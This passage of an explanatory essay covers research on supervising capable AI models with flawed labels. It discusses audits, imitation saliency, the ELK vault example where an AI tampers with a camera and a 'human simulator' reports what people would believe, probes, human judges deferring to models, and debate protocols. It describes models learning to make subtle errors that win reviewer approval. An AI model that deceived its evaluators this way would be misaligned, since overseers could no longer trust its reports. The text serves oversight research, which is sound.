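The sorting itself would not catch the false cited answers if every supervisor accepted answers because they had citations. The supervisors would agree on each of these false answers and on its neighbours, most of which would also be cited, so all 500 errors would go into the most trusted group.

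The method has a better chance of catching these errors because it uses trusted final answers. The judges see the true answer, and the smaller models' continuations have to reach it. If a step makes a false claim and cites a paper for it, continuations that rely on the claim will often reach the wrong answer. The smaller models would then reject the step even if the judge accepted it, and the disagreement would keep the error out of the trusted group. But the method requires a trusted answer to every question, and it misses false steps that still lead to the right answer.

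### How many labels does an audit need?

In an audit, a person checks a random sample of the weak labels, which adds trusted labels directly. This requires no assumption about what the supervisor or the student represents, but the checker must not make the same mistakes as the supervisor.

As before, n random checks miss errors that make up a share s of the data with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

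n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − s),

rounded up. One example is rarely enough to suggest a pattern, so the table also gives the number of checks needed to find three.

| Systematic errors as a share of the data | Checks to find at least one | Checks to find at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 0.5% | 598 | About 1,260 |

The number of checks needed depends on the error's share of the answers and hardly on the size of the data set. Fifty-nine checks are enough for the running example, and would be for ten million answers with the same share of errors.

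A developer can reduce the checking needed by starting with suspicious labels, such as those the student confidently disagreed with before training. This would miss any error the student shares with the supervisor, so some checks should still be random.

### From one error to the rule

Finding one wrong label doesn't reveal why it is wrong. Suppose an audit finds a false answer about vitamins that the supervisor marked correct. The answer is long, sounds confident, contains a number and cites a paper. Any of these features could have misled the supervisor, or the error could be random. Correcting this label leaves the other 499 systematic errors in place.

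To find the rule, the developer can group the audited labels by a shared feature and compare error rates. A typical audit of 59 labels from the running example would look like this.

| | Labels checked | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Without a citation | 53 | 3 | 6% |

If citations were unrelated to the errors, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. That is suggestive, but a developer who compares 20 unrelated features has up to about a 20% chance of finding at least one such split by luck.

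The developer can settle the question with a second audit of another 20 cited answers, expecting about ten wrong labels if the suspicion is right. If cited answers had the same 5% error rate as the others, the chance of finding five or more wrong labels among the 20 would be about 0.3%. In this example, 79 trusted labels are enough to identify a rule that caused 500 errors.

Real rules may be harder to find because the developer has to think of the right feature. For example, Wang and colleagues tested existing language models on factual questions and suspected that models are misled when the names in a question and in the model's answer often appear together. For each question, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both names and divided by the number that mention either. They sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio.

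For two open models, every detector tested got worse as the ratio rose, and in the highest group most did barely better than guessing. Nobody could have seen this feature by reading a single wrong answer. Clustering audited errors by the student's internal representation might suggest features that people wouldn't think of, but someone would still have to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common.

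Developers can also use trusted labels to choose the cut-off for a filter, but this doesn't replace grouping. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 labelled chess puzzles to find a trust score above which at most 10% of weak labels should be wrong. For each possible cut-off, they calculated an upper limit on the true error rate,

observed error rate + √[ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n],

where n is the number of labelled puzzles above the cut-off and δ, which they set at 0.1, is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. The chosen cut-off kept 16.1% of new puzzles, and the error rate among them stayed below 10%.

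The formal guarantee applies to one cut-off chosen in advance. After a correction for trying 3,000 cut-offs, the lowest upper limit was about 15%, so none qualified. Even a valid limit applies only to the average over all the labels the filter keeps. In the running example, a filter could keep 5,000 labels, meet the 10% limit exactly, and still include all 500 false cited answers.

Once the developer knows that citations are the problem, they have two simple remedies. Dropping all 1,000 cited answers removes the 500 systematic errors along with 500 correct labels, so the only errors left are random. The student then has to judge cited answers by what it learned from uncited ones. Checking all 1,000 by hand keeps the examples and corrects their labels, but takes more than twelve times as many trusted labels as finding the rule did.

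## What happens when people supervise models that exceed them?

An audit finds the citation error only if the checkers know which answers are true. When people supervise a model that exceeds them, the best available checkers may be the supervisors themselves. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run, so they could not provide trusted labels for it.

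Trusted labels would still exist for easier tasks, but a model would have to generalize from them to tasks that nobody can check.

### Imitation saliency

Human supervisors may also be unusually easy for a capable model to copy, a concern Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. For example, a model trained on thousands of online arguments has probably processed many in which people give way when someone cites a source.

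Larger student models copied fewer of their small supervisors' mistakes. But even strong students mostly repeated the supervisor's verdict when it was in the prompt. The trend may therefore not hold when the supervisor is a person, because models have already learned people's habits from their training text.

Burns and colleagues also worry that pretraining made the right answers too easy to recover from their student models. The pretraining text probably included simple science questions much like those in the tests, with answers written by people. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in training text and might be harder to draw out.

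An experiment with images tested this second worry. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised newer models that had been trained on unlabeled images. These students became much more accurate than AlexNet, so weak supervision can draw out abilities that a model never saw demonstrated. The experiment doesn't resolve the question of imitation saliency, because the students' earlier training hadn't taught them what errors AlexNet makes.

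### The human simulator

The concern is older than the weak-to-strong experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the series whose predicted video looks good. Some videos look good only because the actions tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake.

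To predict such a video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere inside it. The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that uses this internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to judge. Two very different reporters would do well in that training:

- A direct translator puts what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms.
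- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data favours the simulator, because the simulator predicts the mistake. In the running example, a student that considers only whether answers are true can't get its average loss below about 0.30, because it has to treat the systematic errors as random. A student that also uses the citation rule can reach about 0.18. With perfect labels, the two students would have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would find.

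In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of both points. They consider "robustly capable" agents, which choose the highest-scoring answer however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. For example, an engineer might label every piece of training code correctly and later miss a subtle bug. Until then, a model that predicts the engineer's verdict would have scored as well as one that predicts whether the code works.

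These theorems give little indication of how likely the outcome is. An agent that always chooses the highest-scoring answer will, almost by definition, tell its evaluator what the evaluator believes. Real students have limited data and strong prior knowledge, and they corrected many of their supervisors' errors. The result for perfect labels applies to training that has no preference among robustly capable agents. Training that favoured simple answers, or that examined the model's internal state, might favour the honest agent.

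### Does a capable model also represent the truth?

The case for optimism is that a model that can do a task probably also represents whether someone has done it well. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should have a good idea of whether the code does what the user asked. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that the most natural way for a model to answer a question is to translate what it knows directly into an answer, since it has already worked out what is going on.

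Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on their student models' internal states and found some support for this. The figures are averages over several language tasks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on true labels, with the student left as it was | 72% |
| Student fine-tuned on weak labels, then a probe trained on true labels | 78% |
| Student fine-tuned on true labels | 82% |

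Fine-tuning a student on flawed labels made the truth easier to read from its internal state. A probe of that state was also noticeably more accurate than the student's answers, so the state contained information that the answers didn't reflect. But the probe required true labels, and the result is an average over natural errors, so it doesn't show whether the same would hold for a systematic error.

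A model's skill at predicting evaluators might be useful. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe a better one when they use the model. In one test, a model checked a user's answers to one-digit additions and earned reward for agreeing with wrong ones. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and in training the level was always moderate or higher.

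When the prompt then described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. The benefit was unreliable, since the model kept its original habit of agreeing in three of the nine training runs. The method also needs accurate descriptions of evaluators who differ in the relevant way, and people can't describe a bias they haven't noticed, such as a supervisor's trust in citations.

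### Features that stand out more than truth

Even if a model represents the truth, a developer still has to pick it out from everything else the model represents. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that attempt this without labels for the task. Some used no labels at all, such as a probe that searches for a direction in the model's internal state along which a statement and its denial get opposite scores. Others learned from true labels on a much easier task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger.

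The researchers chose data in which another feature competed with the one they wanted. Llama 3.1 8B was the model throughout these tests.

| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct solution to a maths problem | A character in the prompt agrees with one solution | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| The same | One solution has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
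| The same | One solution is in a different tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is true | The statement's political leaning | Nearly all methods followed the leaning more than the truth |
| Judge whether a news comment is sexually explicit | Whether it is toxic | Nearly all followed toxicity about as much or more |

In the maths problems, the most harmful feature was someone's opinion about the answer, which is close to what a human simulator would report. The competing features were unrelated to the right answers, so following them did not make a method more accurate.

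Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least one of them tracked truth. They weighted the probes either by how well they agreed with one another or by how well they did on the easy task. Combinations of one type of probe were the only method that tracked truth more than political leaning. No combination worked reliably across all the tests, and neither did training a probe on unlabelled data and easy labels together. Weighting by agreement can't help if most of the probes track political leaning.

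Two other sets of tests dropped more of the features that make the usual benchmarks easier. In one, the methods had to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the probe trained on the easy task did well, with an AUC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but its AUC was only 0.67 on the smaller model. No other method exceeded 0.75. In the other, the researchers mixed maths solutions with opinions on political questions that have no correct answer, and every method assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths.

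These results may make the methods that used no labels look better than they are, because the researchers used true labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true". On the other hand, they didn't test weak-to-strong fine-tuning, which might do better. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, since a developer who needs these methods has no true labels to check against.

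### People who judge with help

People judging a model's answers can question the model, read arguments for both sides or search the web. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether doing so makes them more accurate than simply believing the model would.

Recchia and colleagues first re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model outscored both unassisted people and the model on MMLU questions. Participants tended to do worse in longer conversations, sending an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

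That strategy can look like good supervision. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the others and of the whole set. Together they score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%,

which beats them both. Yet on 70% of the questions the person has corrected nothing. As the questions get harder, the share that the person knows shrinks, and the person's labels turn into the model's own answers.

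Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered the questions unaided.

| | Chat experiment | Research experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (2023 version) |
| Help for everyone | Free conversation with the model | The model's written answer, then about 20 minutes of web research |
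| Extra help for half of them | The model's arguments for both options | The model's advice on what to research |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of people without extra help | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy of people with extra help | 73% | 73% |

People did not beat the model in either experiment, and in the chat experiment, people without extra help did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003). The research advice made no significant difference overall (p = 0.19). For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

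In the research experiment, participants rated their confidence before seeing the model's answer, after seeing it, and after doing their research. Their average confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, and many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. But their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so it still gave some indication of whether the answer was right.

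Labels of this kind would come close to having all three properties of a systematic, easily learned error. People gave wrong labels on particular questions with growing confidence, and a student could often predict the label from its own answer, without knowing much about people. Recchia and colleagues didn't train a student, so they didn't test whether one would learn the error.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as an unsolved problem. One of its questions is whether developers should give more weight to confident raters or pool the judgements of several. The research experiment suggests confidence would be a poor guide to some errors. Pooling would do little to correct errors that people share because they all defer to the same model.

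The participants were not experts, the forms of help were simple, and the models are now old. Recchia and colleagues say we can infer little from their results about more elaborate methods. But they knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges more than simply seeing a frontier model's chosen answer did.

### Training changes which mistakes remain

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training changes how often reviewers miss mistakes made by AI agents that do safety research. Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch and rewards the ones they overlook. The remaining mistakes will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

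A reviewer error rate measured before training can therefore be much too low afterwards. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and reviewers catch 90% of its obvious errors but only 10% of its subtle ones. The table compares the situation before training with two possible outcomes.

| | Before training | After, with subtle errors unchanged | After, with more subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 180 | 10 | 10 |
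| Subtle errors | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 164 | 11 | 15 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 36 | 19 | 55 |
| Share of errors missed | 18% | 63% | 79% |
| Missed errors expected from the 18% rate | 36 | 2 | 3 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in all three columns. In the middle column, training has helped: they miss 19 errors, down from 36. But a developer who relies on the old rate will expect them to miss about two. In the last column, the model has also learned to make subtle errors, because these win approval, so the reviewers miss more errors than before training and catch over 90% fewer.

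Bowkis and colleagues argue that the effect exists but haven't measured how strong it is in real research. Egashira and colleagues show it on a small scale, in verifier experiments with planted errors.

Other features of AI research could make matters worse. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test for deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Their results may also share a hidden flaw. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

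### Debate when the judge is sometimes wrong

Debate is one proposal for making hard questions easier to judge. An AI system defends a claim and another attacks it. They break the claim into smaller ones until they reach a question that a person can answer. Bowkis and colleagues object that such methods assume the person will answer those questions correctly.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a weaker assumption: that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. In symbols,

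P(the human is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

The debate then gets an extra rule, with three parts.

1. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions for rejection.
2. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate consults the human on a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other.

Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 100 smaller claims are true, μ weights them equally, and ε is 5%. Bob can then overwrite five answers.

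| Smaller claims that are true | Claims the human accepts | Claims left after Bob overwrites five | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 53 | 48 | Alice loses, and the claim is false |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | Alice wins, and the claim is true |
| 53 | 53 | 48 | Alice loses, although the claim is true |

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that holds up whichever fraction ε of the questions the human gets wrong. That includes the questions the human actually gets wrong, so Alice can't win with a false claim by relying on those errors. As the last row shows, true claims with a narrow margin also lose, so a loss for Alice doesn't show that the claim is false.

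A classifier that covers every possible question is far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, afresh each time, whether to reject a given question. Sampling questions from μ shows whether the copy rejects too many. But the copy would have to plan for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds for debaters with limited computing power.

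Later work on debate also penalises fragile arguments. In the protocol that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose, Alice loses if Bob shows that a claim depends too heavily on small errors in its parts. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 do, a single bad paper would overturn the claim, so Bob can object. If Alice says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones Alice has misdescribed. Bob picks one of Alice's supporting papers at random and has a chance of at least

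(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

of exposing a lie. That figure assumes a judge who is right about the paper. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of all the papers, it could fall to 17.5%, and if the judge wrongly accepts a sixth of them, to zero. A limit on fragile arguments therefore gives some protection against a mistaken judge, as long as the mistakes are rare *among the questions that come up*.

### Which questions does ε refer to?

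That condition is the main difficulty with Irving's proposal. The distribution μ could describe the questions people ordinarily face, or the questions that trained debaters put to them, and Irving stresses that these may be very different. Suppose people are wrong on 2% of ordinary questions, all of an unusual kind. If trained debaters steer half their debates to questions of that kind, people will be wrong about half the time. Letting Bob overwrite 2% of the answers would correct only a small part of these errors.

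Measuring Bob's allowance against ordinary questions has the opposite problem. Wei Dai notes in a comment on Irving's post that any one claim may depend on a tiny share of all possible questions. If Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the claim, he could overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice could win only by proving the claim without the human's help. Dai wasn't sure how far this analogy applies, and Irving's reply doesn't address it.

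Developers can at least record which questions trained debaters ask. They would have to keep doing so, because further training could shift the debates towards questions that people get wrong more often.

Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with the human ones. One of Irving's two partial solutions is to have a larger team, with more expertise and more time, answer a sample of the questions. In some cases their answers would be more accurate, and the difference between the two sets of answers would give some idea of ε if the developer knows μ. This would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance but miss any misconception that the experts share.

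The alternative is to raise ε until the debaters stop making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". The procedure finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's real error rate could be higher.
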